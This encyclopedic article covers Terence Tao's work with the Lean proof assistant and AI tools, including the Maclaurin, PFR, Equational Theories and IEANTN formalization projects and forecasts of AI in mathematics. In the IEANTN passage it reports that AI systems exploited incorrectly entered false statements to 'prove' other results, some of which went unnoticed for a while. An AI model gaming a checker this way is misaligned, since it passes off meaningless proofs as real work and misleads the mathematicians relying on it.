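# Terence Tao's advocacy for Lean and AI-assisted formalization

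## What is Lean, and what did Tao find when he used it with AI tools?

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He began using the proof assistant Lean in October 2023 and has since become the best-known mathematician to argue for machine-checked proofs and for using AI to help write them.

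A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof that a mathematician has written as code. Lean is the one mathematicians use most, and its current version is Lean 4. Formalization means rewriting a definition, statement or proof in a language that such software can check.

### How Lean checks a proof

*The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean, includes the early example `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by`. Here `two_eq_two` is the theorem's name, `2 = 2` is the claim, and the proof goes after `by`. A panel beside the code shows the current goal, which starts as 2 = 2. The user writes the proof by typing commands called tactics. A tactic may close the goal, rewrite it or split it into smaller goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

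Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof of any statement, true or false, which makes it useful as a placeholder. A mathematician can outline a long argument, put `sorry` in each gap, confirm that the pieces would fit together, and finish the project later by replacing every `sorry` with a proof.

The tactics assemble one long, fully explicit proof. The kernel, a small core program inside Lean, does the final check on that proof. *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, explains that the kernel certifies everything and that any `sorry` remains in the assembled proof, where a single command can find it. A faulty tactic or a bad suggestion from an AI model therefore wastes time, but the kernel still rejects the invalid proof.

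Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have already formalized. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said the growth of such libraries was one reason formal mathematics had become practical. Contributors had already worked up from the axioms to undergraduate subjects such as calculus and topology, so newcomers could start from there.

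A passed check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) named two ways a checked result could still mislead. The checker could contain a hidden bug, which is why its developers keep it as small as possible, or the formal definitions could differ subtly from the ones a human reader has in mind. He thought both unlikely, especially where the formal proof follows the human one closely.

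A definition in Lean can easily differ from the textbook one. Textbooks leave division by zero undefined, but in Tao's *Lean formalization of Analysis I*, as in Mathlib, it returns a "junk" value, such as 0, because Lean handles functions better when they are defined for every input. A formal statement that divides by zero therefore has a definite meaning and may be provable, even though no textbook would assert it.

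In IEANTN, Tao's project to formalize numerical estimates in number theory, contributors had entered many results from the literature as statements with `sorry` in place of the proof. They had entered some of these incorrectly, making them false. Since anything can be proved from a false statement, AI systems for formalization often exploited these errors to "prove" other results, Tao (2026) reported in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*. Human reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when later, difficult theorems were also proved with no effort. The same AI systems were good at finding counterexamples to incorrectly entered statements, but attempts to search the whole collection this way were far from comprehensive, so somebody still has to read each statement and check what it assumes.

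### The Maclaurin project

Tao had known about computer-verified mathematics for years but thought it usually wasn't worth the effort. Kevin Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) traces the change to July 2022, when Tao began organising a February 2023 workshop on how computers were assisting mathematical research. His co-organisers included Kevin Buzzard, then the most visible advocate of formal mathematics. Tao expected Lean to take months to learn, but Buzzard talked him into trying it. Tao also felt that he could hardly keep promoting machine-assisted proof without doing any. On 9 October 2023 he announced on social media that he would learn Lean 4, with AI assistance as necessary.

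For practice he chose a question from the online forum MathOverflow, about symmetric means. Given a list of $n$ numbers, the mean $s_k$ is the average of all products of $k$ of them. For the list 1, 2, 3 this gives $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 11/3$ and $s_3 = 6$. Maclaurin's classical inequality concerns non-negative numbers, and it says that $s_1$, the square root of $s_2$, the cube root of $s_3$ and so on never increase. Here they are 2, about 1.91 and about 1.82. Negative numbers break the rule: for the list 1, −1 the first mean is 0 and the second is −1. Tao (2023), in *A Maclaurin Type Inequality*, proved a substitute that allows negative numbers by using two neighbouring means at once. To state the form he gave to Lean, fix $l$ and write $M_j = \sqrt{l/j}\,\sqrt[j]{|s_j|}$ for each $j$ up to $l$. The inequality is then

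$$\sqrt[l]{|s_l|} \le C \max(M_k, M_{k+1})$$

for all $1 \le k < l \le n$, where $C$ is a fixed constant. The paper was about ten pages long, and Tao thought that formalizing it might take a week.

Tao spent much of the time on steps that were not in the paper. For example, no mathematician would explain why three numbers that are each greater than 1 have a sum of at least 3. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from a rule or an earlier theorem, and the principle that inequalities can be added is a theorem, so Tao had to search Mathlib for the lemma that covered his case.

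Tao also had trouble with number types. On paper, the symbol 3 can stand for a natural number, an integer or a real number. In Lean these are objects of different types, and a lemma about real numbers does not apply to a natural number until the user converts it. Tao's inequality mixes the types throughout, since $k$ and $l$ are natural numbers and the means are real. Hartnett reports that the proof kept failing to compile because Tao had not given the correct type somewhere.

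In a post of 17 October 2023, Tao complained that the minor "obvious" facts were often the hardest to formalize, such as the fact that a polynomial which is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. Four days later, Tao (2023) finished formalizing a theorem whose proof takes less than a page in the paper and 200 lines in Lean. About 50 of those lines were needed to prove that the function $\log(e^t + a)$ is convex, which the paper had treated as a routine calculus exercise. By 27 October, Tao (2023) was spending about an hour on each line of proof. His own ignorance of Lean had slowed him down in the first week, but now the obstacle was the tools, which lagged behind those in ordinary computer algebra packages.

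The hard steps, by contrast, were easy to formalize. This is probably because a step counts as hard when its idea is difficult to find, and once an author has written that idea out carefully, there is little left to add. Authors don't write down obvious steps because readers fill them in from habit. Tao's 2024 article gives the example of the products (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) of three sets. Mathematicians treat them as the same object, but they are different in most formal systems, so someone has to prove that switching between them doesn't affect the argument.

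Tao finished on 6 November 2023 and wrote in his closing post that the project had taken perhaps a hundred hours over a month. He found one real error in the paper, which he explained in a post on 24 October 2023. The quantity $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$ blows up when $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, because the denominator is then zero. He repaired the argument by treating small values of $n$ separately, which made the constant worse. Otherwise he found only very small typos and some mild simplifications, and he had not expected deep insights from such an elementary paper. The formal version also gave an explicit value for $C$ of $160e^7$, or roughly 175,000.

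He also found Lean far superior to ordinary writing for changing a parameter at the start of a long argument. The compiler quickly marked every later place that might need adjusting. On paper, the same change means dozens of small edits, which often introduce new errors.

### Experiments with AI copilots

An AI copilot is a language model that suggests or writes code while a person directs the work. Tao used two in the Maclaurin project. GPT greatly sped up his first lessons in Lean's syntax, and GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the user types, could often supply one or more correct lines at a time. He still had to ask people on the Lean community's forum about undocumented tricks. Some forum members also wrote new tactics for him, including one that converts inequalities between natural numbers into inequalities between real numbers.

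Tao found that Copilot worked best when it had a pattern to follow. In a post of 19 November 2023, he described writing one line of code and then a comment in plain English describing a similar line, which Copilot would often produce by adapting the first. In 2024 he said Copilot gave him a small but noticeable speedup. His results with GPT-4 were mixed once he went beyond simple code. He asked it how to calculate how fast a certain probability decays, to see whether it would find the relevant theorem, and it produced mathematical nonsense that nevertheless mentioned one of the right ingredients. When he asked for ways to prove a combinatorial identity, its suggestions were mostly obvious, but one was a technique he had overlooked, and it solved the problem. He doubted that a novice could have picked the useful suggestion from the list.

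In 2025 Tao began recording himself at work. His test theorem came from the Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration on simple algebraic laws. The theorem is that if a set has an operation that combines two elements into one, and $x = (yx)((xz)z)$ holds for all $x$, $y$ and $z$, then the set has only one element. The written proof takes about a page. According to DataFunTalk's *Tao Zhe Xuan Shows AI‑Assisted 33‑Minute Blind Proof of a Magma Equation*, Tao split it into very small units, had Copilot generate a skeleton of the code, and filled in the details with `canonical`, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs by fixed rules and without a language model. He edited some lines by hand, and the whole process took 33 minutes. He gave the same theorem to chatbots in a second recording, which eternaldoorman's *Using Claude, ChatGPT to Formalise A Theorem About Magmas in Lean* (2025)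 discusses.

His next project deliberately used AI much less. Tao recalled in *A Lean companion to “Analysis I”* that he had written the textbook *Analysis I* almost twenty years earlier, with an emphasis on foundations such as the construction of the real numbers. The companion, which he announced on 31 May 2025, paraphrases the book in Lean. It leaves the exercises as `sorry` placeholders for readers to fill in, and Tao does not plan to add solutions. The early chapters build each object from scratch, and later ones switch to the Mathlib version. For example, chapter 2 constructs the natural numbers, and an epilogue proves them equivalent to Mathlib's, which the companion uses from chapter 3 on.

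In *Formalization complete*, Tao (2025) reported on 15 July that he had covered every chapter except the introduction. He had not relied strongly on AI, even where it would have been faster, because he wanted to sharpen his own skills. Copilot completed organisational files and produced minor variations, such as a lemma about differences of series once he had written the one about sums. For complex proofs, he had come to prefer stating the main steps first, each with `sorry` in place of a proof, checking that together they give the conclusion, and then breaking each gap into smaller ones until only routine tasks are left.

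Later in 2025 he tried the opposite approach, "vibe coding", in which a language model writes the code from instructions in ordinary language. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on the Xena Project blog, reports that its author's experience of formalizing mathematics with a language model prompted Tao to vibe code Oleg Pikhurko's counterexample to problem 613 in the collection of questions left by Paul Erdős. The post's author thought vibe coding had been the best approach for a novice only during a very brief window.

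In March 2026 Tao published a recording in which he returned to the one-page theorem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs Lean by itself. A comment in the thread *Formalizing a proof in Lean using Claude Code* (helloplanets, 2026) describes the failed attempts that came before it. On the first, Tao asked for the whole proof at once. The agent ran for 45 minutes, used up its budget, crashed the machine and produced nothing usable. The second attempt went step by step and took about 25 minutes, but he had forgotten to share his screen properly. For the third, he wrote the steps down as a recipe.

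pv-ai-ops' *Methodology Guide Advanced AI Agent Orchestration for Lean Mathematical Formalization* (2026), an unofficial summary, lists them. The agent first sets up the notation, then states the main lemmas with `sorry` for every proof. It turns the written argument into Lean line by line, still without justifications, and only then fills the gaps. This is close to the method Tao had used by hand for the textbook. It also protects against crashes, because a file full of `sorry` still compiles and work can resume from there. The agent had trouble with judgement more than with logic. In one place it expanded an expression twice where a single expansion would have let terms cancel, and Tao stepped in with a simpler tactic. While it worked on one lemma he tidied another.

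Thomas Kahle, a mathematician in Magdeburg, replied to Tao that Claude Code could work far more independently. He had given it an old paper of his own and intervened very little. After two weeks it had finished one theorem, which he called not entirely trivial, and was working on another. The two cases are hard to compare because Kahle's agent worked from a research paper and Tao's from a single page.

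In May 2026 Tao reversed the roles, so that people wrote the code and the AI checked it. In *Golfing and stylistically aligning a proof using Claude Code* he called creating content a "blue team" task and verifying it a "red team" task, and argued that AI is even better suited to verifying. The several thousand lines of code defined the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalisation of the ordinary integral that number theorists use and that Mathlib lacked. Mathlib has a long and strict style guide. Tao's first submission, about 300 lines two weeks earlier, had drawn hundreds of comments from Mathlib's moderators, many of them about style. He had Claude Code turn the guide into a checklist and check his files against it.

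Most of what the agent found was trivial, such as a double blank line or a redundant word in a command. When Tao asked about a clumsy proof that split into six cases, the agent advised leaving it alone because a shorter version would be harder to read. One of the agent's edits failed to compile because it left out some arguments, so the agent went back to something close to the original. The agent then suggested a larger change, which broke code in several places but also revealed a much simpler proof of one lemma. Another file then failed because of an unrelated change Tao had made earlier, and he chose to fix that by hand.

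The obvious steps still took a lot of work. The textbook passage the group was following is four or five pages long. It cuts an interval into pieces and puts them in order from left to right, which is easy to picture, but proving in Lean that this is possible took hundreds of lines.

### How much longer does formal writing take?

Tao's first estimate came from the Maclaurin project, where formalizing the paper took about 20 times as long as writing it in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system. The essential Lean files were only about three times as long as his LaTeX source, at a little over 110 kilobytes compared with 37. He suggested that better tools might bring the time ratio down towards the length ratio.

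In a 2024 article on machine-assisted proof, Tao used the term "de Bruijn factor" for the difficulty of writing a correct formal proof divided by that of writing a correct informal one. He again put this ratio at about 20 and falling. In the Scientific American interview that year, he spoke more loosely of formalization taking 10 times as long, and advised waiting in many cases until it took only twice as long. Both times he thought that AI could push the ratio below one, making a formal proof quicker to write than an ordinary one.

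When he finished the textbook companion in July 2025, he expected AI tools to make the process noticeably faster within a year or so. Eleven months later, on 21 June 2026, he posted that AI was completing almost every task he set in IEANTN within hours, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for such tasks. Because this compares AI with human formalizers rather than with ordinary writing, it does not show whether the ratio has dropped below one.

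Larger formalization projects have also become faster. In his 2024 article, Tao cited Buzzard's estimate that formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take at least five years. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that a team of Claude agents had done it in 11 days.

Some of the time saved on writing proofs now goes into reading them. In June, Tao described AI proofs that ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, contained redundant code and often used the wrong level of abstraction. Sorting them out had become the slowest part of the work.

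## How do the large formal collaborations he calls for work?

Slow checking also limited the open collaborations Tao joined long before he used Lean. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted a problem on his blog, invited anyone with an idea to comment, and called the experiment the Polymath Project. Within a few months dozens of people had written thousands of comments and proved a more exact version of the Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear when someone colours the cells of a grid. Fifteen more Polymath projects followed over the next decade, and Tao led some of them.

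Tao had advised Gowers to look for problems that break into simpler ones, so that people could work in parallel. But according to Hartnett, every extra participant could also contribute a mistake, which only a moderator who read everything could catch. Conventional teams avoid this by staying small. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Equational Theories Project* that such teams usually have fewer than ten members, who share a background and check one another's work, which fifty strangers in different time zones can't do.

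### Blueprints, claims and automatic checks

Tao's solution is to have Lean do most of the moderator's checking. The organisers first write a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into small lemmas and links each one to its Lean code. The blueprint software draws a graph of which lemmas depend on which, coloured to show what is finished. Each lemma starts in Lean as a statement with `sorry` in place of its proof.

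A volunteer claims one lemma, so that nobody else works on it, then writes the proof and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's shared files. A server compiles the whole project with the change included, which exposes anything the change breaks elsewhere. If the project compiles, a maintainer who approves the proof merges it.

In an early post on this way of working, Tao was struck by how separate people's jobs can be. A contributor can prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument. Someone who understands the argument can work on the blueprint without knowing Lean, and a Lean expert can improve the definitions without knowing the field.

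The maintainers still have to review the statements and definitions, which Lean can't vouch for, as well as the scripts that run the project.

### PFR: three weeks in 2023

Tao first tried this on a theorem of his own. Take a set $A$ and let $A + A$ be the set of all sums of two of its members. The numbers 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums, while ten numbers with no pattern can give 55. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) says that sets with few distinct sums are highly structured. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved it for strings of $n$ bits, which they added position by position without carrying. If

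$$|A + A| \le K|A|,$$

then at most $2K^{12}$ shifted copies of one subgroup $H$ cover $A$, and $H$ is no larger than $A$. A subgroup here is a set of strings that contains the sum of any two of its members. The word "polynomial" refers to the bound $2K^{12}$.

Tao and his three collaborators posted their proof on 9 November 2023. The other three weren't especially interested in learning Lean, so on 13 November Tao opened a channel on the Lean community's forum and asked for volunteers. Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student in Stockholm, had set up a rough blueprint in 13 sections. Tao split the argument into lemmas that each took about five lines to prove, compared with perhaps 20 in an ordinary paper. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 open tasks for people to claim. Six days later he worried about having more volunteers than work and suggested a small extra task, which Kim Morrison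 finished in 46 minutes.

Tao (2023) announced on 5 December, in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, that no `sorry` remained. He estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He had spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating people, and he took this as a sign that mathematicians could lead such projects without being skilled Lean programmers, as long as they could at least state lemmas in Lean.

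Much of the effort went into background material. Rémy Degenne, one of the main contributors, wrote more than 5,000 lines and thought that none of them concerned the main part of the paper. They all dealt with entropy, a measure of uncertainty covered in an appendix to the paper. In the final stretch, the group struggled with basic properties of independent random variables. The formalization turned up only very minor typos in the paper. The blueprint had more slips, such as missing standard assumptions, but they were easy to fix.

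Soon after Tao's post, Johan Commelin, a mathematician at Utrecht University who directs the Mathlib initiative, questioned how widely the lesson applied. He argued that Tao had received so much help because a famous team had just settled an open conjecture. He added that nobody yet knew how mathematicians would credit formalizers or how the job market would value their work.

Tao accepted the point about credit. He offered to mention contributions in letters of reference and said the paper would link to the project. He was less sure about naming contributors in the paper, because he didn't know how large a contribution should earn a mention. He thought a planned journal on formalization might help, but that numerical scores for contributors would be too easy to game. His next large project gave contributors more credit by listing 34 authors on its paper. Commelin's other objection still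 applied, because Tao was again the person asking for help.

### The Equational Theories Project

PFR started from a finished proof. On 25 September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project (ETP) to see whether the same methods could produce new mathematics. The project is about magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one and need not obey any other rule. A law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements, and one law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

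For example, the constant law is $x ◇ y = z ◇ w$, so every combination gives the same result. It implies the commutative law, $x ◇ y = y ◇ x$, which is the case where $z = y$ and $w = x$.

The commutative law does not imply the associative law, $x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z$. One magma is enough to prove this, such as the set {0, 1} with the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. NAND is commutative because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. But it is not associative, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0.

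The project covered all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, up to symmetry and the renaming of variables. These laws form 22,033,636 ordered pairs, or 22,028,942 excluding pairs of a law with itself. The first law implies the second in 8,178,279 (37.12%) of the full set of pairs.

Contributors had to prove only 10,657 of the true implications directly. The rest follow from chaining implications together and from reversing the order of the operation throughout, which turns one implication into another. Bolan and colleagues used programs outside Lean to derive these, so Lean has checked a set of results from which the whole map follows, but not the map as a single theorem.

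Most false implications gave way to simple searches. Contributors ran through all magmas with up to four elements, about 4.3 billion of them, and found 524 that together refuted more than 13 million implications. With five elements there are roughly $3 \times 10^{17}$ magmas, too many to try, so they looked for counterexamples with a convenient formula. For instance, define $x ◇ y$ as the remainder of $x + 7y$ on division by 11. This satisfies

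$$x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y),$$

since the right-hand side works out to $56x + 99y$, which leaves the same remainder as $x$. But $x ◇ x$ is $8x$, so the law does not imply $x ◇ x = x$. Where no finite magma would do, contributors often built an infinite one by filling in its table entry by entry, following rules that prevented later conflicts.

The simple methods worked quickly, and Hartnett reports that contributors resolved more than 99% of the implications within days. After a month, 238 remained. By the end of March 2025, the group had been stuck on four for several weeks, and many people had drifted away. The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025. About two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest to disprove, that law 1729 implies law 817, took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

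Automated theorem provers, which search by fixed logical rules, did far more than language models, although some participants had at first hoped that the models would write many of the proofs. The provers quickly supplied a set of true implications from which the rest follow. Language models helped to write the project's visual tools and completed some lines of Lean. ChatGPT also guessed a set of rewriting rules that, once contributors had verified it, settled every implication from one law. On the difficult cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already thought of. These were publicly available models of 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison is out of date.

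The collaboration also needed better tools. In PFR, Tao had recorded by hand who claimed each task. ETP used a script that assigned each task to one person and moved it across a public dashboard as work advanced, and the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem later adopted this method. ETP's organisers regretted starting with too few maintainers. Contributors built a theory of free magmas before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had the concept, and by then replacing their version wasn't worth the effort.

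Formalizing the proofs in Lean exposed nontrivial errors in many of the informal versions. Petracci, who wrote a master's thesis on the project, found errors in one of them while formalizing it.

### An open case and a new construction

The only question left about finite magmas, apart from its mirror image, is whether law 677, $x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))$, implies law 255, $x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x$. It doesn't for infinite magmas. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that it doesn't for finite ones either, but they have found no counterexample.

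*FINITE*, a discussion thread Tao opened in 2024, is a good example of people and automated provers working together. On 7 December, Jose Brox posted a prover's proof that the implication holds under an extra assumption. About eight hours later, Matthew Bolan and Tao had extracted the idea by hand. In a finite magma that satisfies law 677, for every $y$, each element can be written as $y ◇ a$ for some $a$. Multiplying on the left by $y$ therefore never sends two different elements to the same place, so one can cancel $y$.

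If $y ◇ x = x$ for some $y$, then law 677 becomes $x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y))$, and cancelling $y$ gives $x = x ◇ (x ◇ y)$. Replacing $y$ by $x$ in law 677 gives $x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x))$. Comparing the two and cancelling $x$ twice gives $y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x$, so $y ◇ x = x$ is law 255. A counterexample must therefore contain an element $x$ for which no such $y$ exists. Contributors have since built many finite magmas that satisfy law 677, including one with 166 elements, but the question was still open in February 2026.

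Some mathematicians doubted that the project was worth doing. John Baez called it "a colossal waste of time", but added that he felt the same about college football, which plenty of people like. Kevin Buzzard enjoyed the social experiment but found the mathematics elementary and weird.

The project's contributors developed a construction they call magma cohomology, after group cohomology, a well-studied theory of when and how groups can be extended to larger ones. To enlarge a magma, they replace each element $x$ with several pairs $(x, s)$. The first entries combine as before, while the second combine by a rule that may depend on the first. A well-chosen rule preserves one law and breaks another, which shows that the first law doesn't imply the second. Tao asked Baez, an expert on cohomology, whether he knew of the construction, and he didn't. That is good evidence that the idea was new,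 but so far its known uses are within the project.

### Number theory at the scale of many papers

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to $x$ is close to $x / \log x$ when $x$ is large. The Prime Number Theorem and More (PNT+) project, which Bolan and colleagues date to 2024, set out to formalize the theorem and related results. Alex Kontorovich, who designed its blueprint, recalls in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would volunteer for tasks, and that progress was slow but steady. PFR had moved much faster, perhaps because its fame drew help, as Commelin suspects. PNT+ also needed more groundwork because key results in complex analysis were missing.

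An AI agent supplied those results. Math Inc. announced in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that its agent had helped it finish formalizing the strong prime number theorem, a version with a sharper error bound, after three weeks. The formalization came to about 25,000 lines of Lean and more than 1,000 theorems and definitions.

Tao launched the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN) inside PNT+ in 2025, with Math Inc. as sponsor. "Explicit" means that every constant has a numerical value. Many theorems about primes hold only for "sufficiently large" numbers and don't specify how large. To prove something for all numbers, mathematicians need the actual constants, plus a computer check of the smaller cases. A typical explicit result concerns $\theta(x)$, the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to $x$:

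$$|\theta(x) - x| \le 5.9651 \times 10^{-7}\,x \quad \text{for } x \ge e^{30}.$$

Papers in explicit analytic number theory take constants from earlier papers, so one arithmetic error can make all the later bounds untrustworthy. Tao wants to formalize the whole chain of results in Lean and then have AI update it, like a spreadsheet, whenever somebody improves a constant. *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, the project's page at IPAM, its host institute at UCLA, justifies heavy use of AI on the grounds that these calculations give human mathematicians little insight or experience.

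The errors found by May 2026 were mostly minor, though some slightly weakened a published bound. Many printed tables were wrong in the last digit because they relied on ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. The Lean versions therefore loosen each bound by a small margin, such as a factor of 1.01.

In his slides that month, Tao distinguished four levels of quality for formal proofs:

| Level | What its authors aim for | Examples |
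|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Proofs that others can reuse and maintain, in one consistent style | Mathlib |
| Publication | Careful proofs for a specific application | PNT+, published papers |
| Prototype | Fast development in a loose structure | IEANTN, lecture notes |
| Bare proof | Only that the theorem is true, or that someone can formalize it | – |

Contributors can move the better parts of a prototype into Mathlib. They have already moved Chebyshev's theorems, which give rough bounds on the number of primes below a given value, from IEANTN.

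### What AI leaves for volunteers to do

By January 2026, AI had already changed how volunteers worked. *Update on tertiary estimate projects* (Tao, 2026) listed 14 tasks towards one theorem about least common multiples, and the first proof arrived an hour and a half later. Pietro Monticone claimed one task after another. When he doubted a bound containing the constant 3.37, he gave it to the AI system Aristotle, which immediately proved it false. Tao told the group to lower the constant or skip the step, since he had simplified the formula for human readers and an AI didn't need that. A day and a half after posting the list, Tao wrote in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (2026) that the work was nearly done.

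By the time of Tao's post of 21 June, AI was finishing such tasks in hours instead of weeks, and the slow part was sorting out its proofs. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* compares his complaint with an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code had formalized. The agent should have proved that two quantities are equal, but it proved only that if one is zero, so is the other. That was enough for the theorem but useless to anyone who needed the equality elsewhere. The agent had also invented new names for things the library already contained.

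This undermines the original division of labor, in which volunteers wrote the proofs and the computer did most of the checking. Someone again has to read everything, as in Polymath, but now to judge whether a correct proof is usable. That job is harder to share among strangers because deciding which definitions a project needs requires understanding the whole project, whereas a volunteer could prove a five-line lemma without knowing the rest of the argument. The small tasks also helped newcomers join. Bolan and colleagues credit ETP's low entry requirements with attracting people who had no graduate training in mathematics.

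How much clumsy proofs matter depends on the standard a project sets. IEANTN can tolerate them because it is a prototype and few people wanted to do its calculations anyway, but a shared library that others build on for years can't. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026) supports a large, coordinated formalization effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

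People still do much of the planning. When the number theorist Harald Helfgott offered a new paper to IEANTN, Tao asked him to arrange its theorems and proofs so that each result came after the ones it used. Tao thought an author could do this more easily than an outsider. He would then turn the arranged results into a blueprint. Three of Tao's students are building AI systems that adapt existing proofs to new constants. In May, these systems took several hours per attempt and didn't always find the best bound.

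## What did he predict about AI as a co-author, and how has it turned out?

Tao predicted large collaborations and machine-checked papers long before either was practical. In November 2014 he sat on a panel with the four other first winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics. He said, without giving a date, that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of other people and write papers in a language that software would convert into formal code. The author would sometimes get a compilation error because the computer could not follow a step. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other laureates treated this idea as preposterous.

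### From co-author to co-pilot

In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (June 2023) wrote that he expected 2026-level AI "will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", and in many other fields, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic algebra software. He wrote that AI could already give a working mathematician hints and promising leads. He also predicted embarrassing mistakes, controversies and heated debates.

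In 2024 he sounded more cautious. The Scientific American interviewer told him that two co-founders of the AI company xAI expected machines to beat any human at finding proofs within two to three years. Tao thought that was a little aggressive. He said that in three years AI would be a great co-pilot, and a mathematician could ask it to prove one step that seemed true. It would automate the boring parts first, and people would direct it, perhaps having it prove hundreds or thousands of theorems at a time. He could also imagine 20 people and a group of AIs proving a big theorem piece by piece, but he thought that was many years away.

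Tao's article *Machine assisted proof* opened the January 2025 issue of the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, as Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* noted. In it, he predicted that AI would be a valuable assistant that would suggest ideas, catch errors and check routine cases. He did not expect AI to solve complex problems by itself, which he called science fiction.

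In September 2024, Tao tested a new OpenAI model on difficult problems and said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Nicholson (2026), in a post on OpenAI's own forum titled *Terence Tao*, compared this with Tao's March 2026 judgment that current models were "ready for primetime".

### Why pair a language model with Lean?

Language models produce plausible answers without making sure they are right. In an example from Tao's article, GPT-4 was asked to calculate 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. It first answered 120, then set out the steps and got 92, which is correct. When asked about the difference, it called the first answer a typo.

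Lean has the opposite weakness, since it rejects invalid proofs but has no ideas of its own. Tao therefore wanted to connect the two in a loop. The model writes a proof in Lean, Lean returns any errors, and the model tries again. A low success rate then costs only computing time. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

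$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Without a checker, somebody would have to read 500 plausible proofs to find the five or so that work.

The same arrangement helps explain why AI improved so quickly at proofs. Tao's slides for *Math 2.0* (2026), an October lecture, list three features that make mathematical problems suitable for machine learning: computers can verify the answers, nobody needs to run a physical experiment, and a huge literature is available in digital form. AI companies put mathematics ahead of subjects that lack one of these features. Tao's 2023 forecast had included "many other fields", but in October 2026 he thought AI was still inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

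### Capability went past the forecast

For a while, AI developed much as Tao had described in 2024. In a March 2026 paper, he needed an inequality about trigonometric polynomials that he suspected was true but could not prove. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, confirmed it numerically. ChatGPT Pro then classified it as a type of approximation problem and supplied a proof.

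Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in early 2025. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Tao warned in that article that AI's successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

The First Proof project avoids that problem by fixing its questions in advance. Mathematicians contribute ten research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts referee the AI solutions. Tao (2026) reported in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that seven of the ten problems in the second round received at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. The four AI systems used models that were public in late May 2026, and running them cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

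The Erdős problems are a weaker test. By August, the website that collects them held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thought many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to check them themselves. The number of submissions is therefore evidence that AI can produce proofs easily, but not a count of the problems it has solved.

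The Navier–Stokes result is much stronger evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Tao wrote in his 2024 article that this "still remains out of reach". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, with a write-up and a Lean formalization. Guillen (2026) specifies in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the result is for a fluid with forcing, meaning that an outside force acts on it.

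OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. In 2014, Tao had imagined hundreds of people working on one project, and his own collaborations have involved dozens, but this project involved almost no people.

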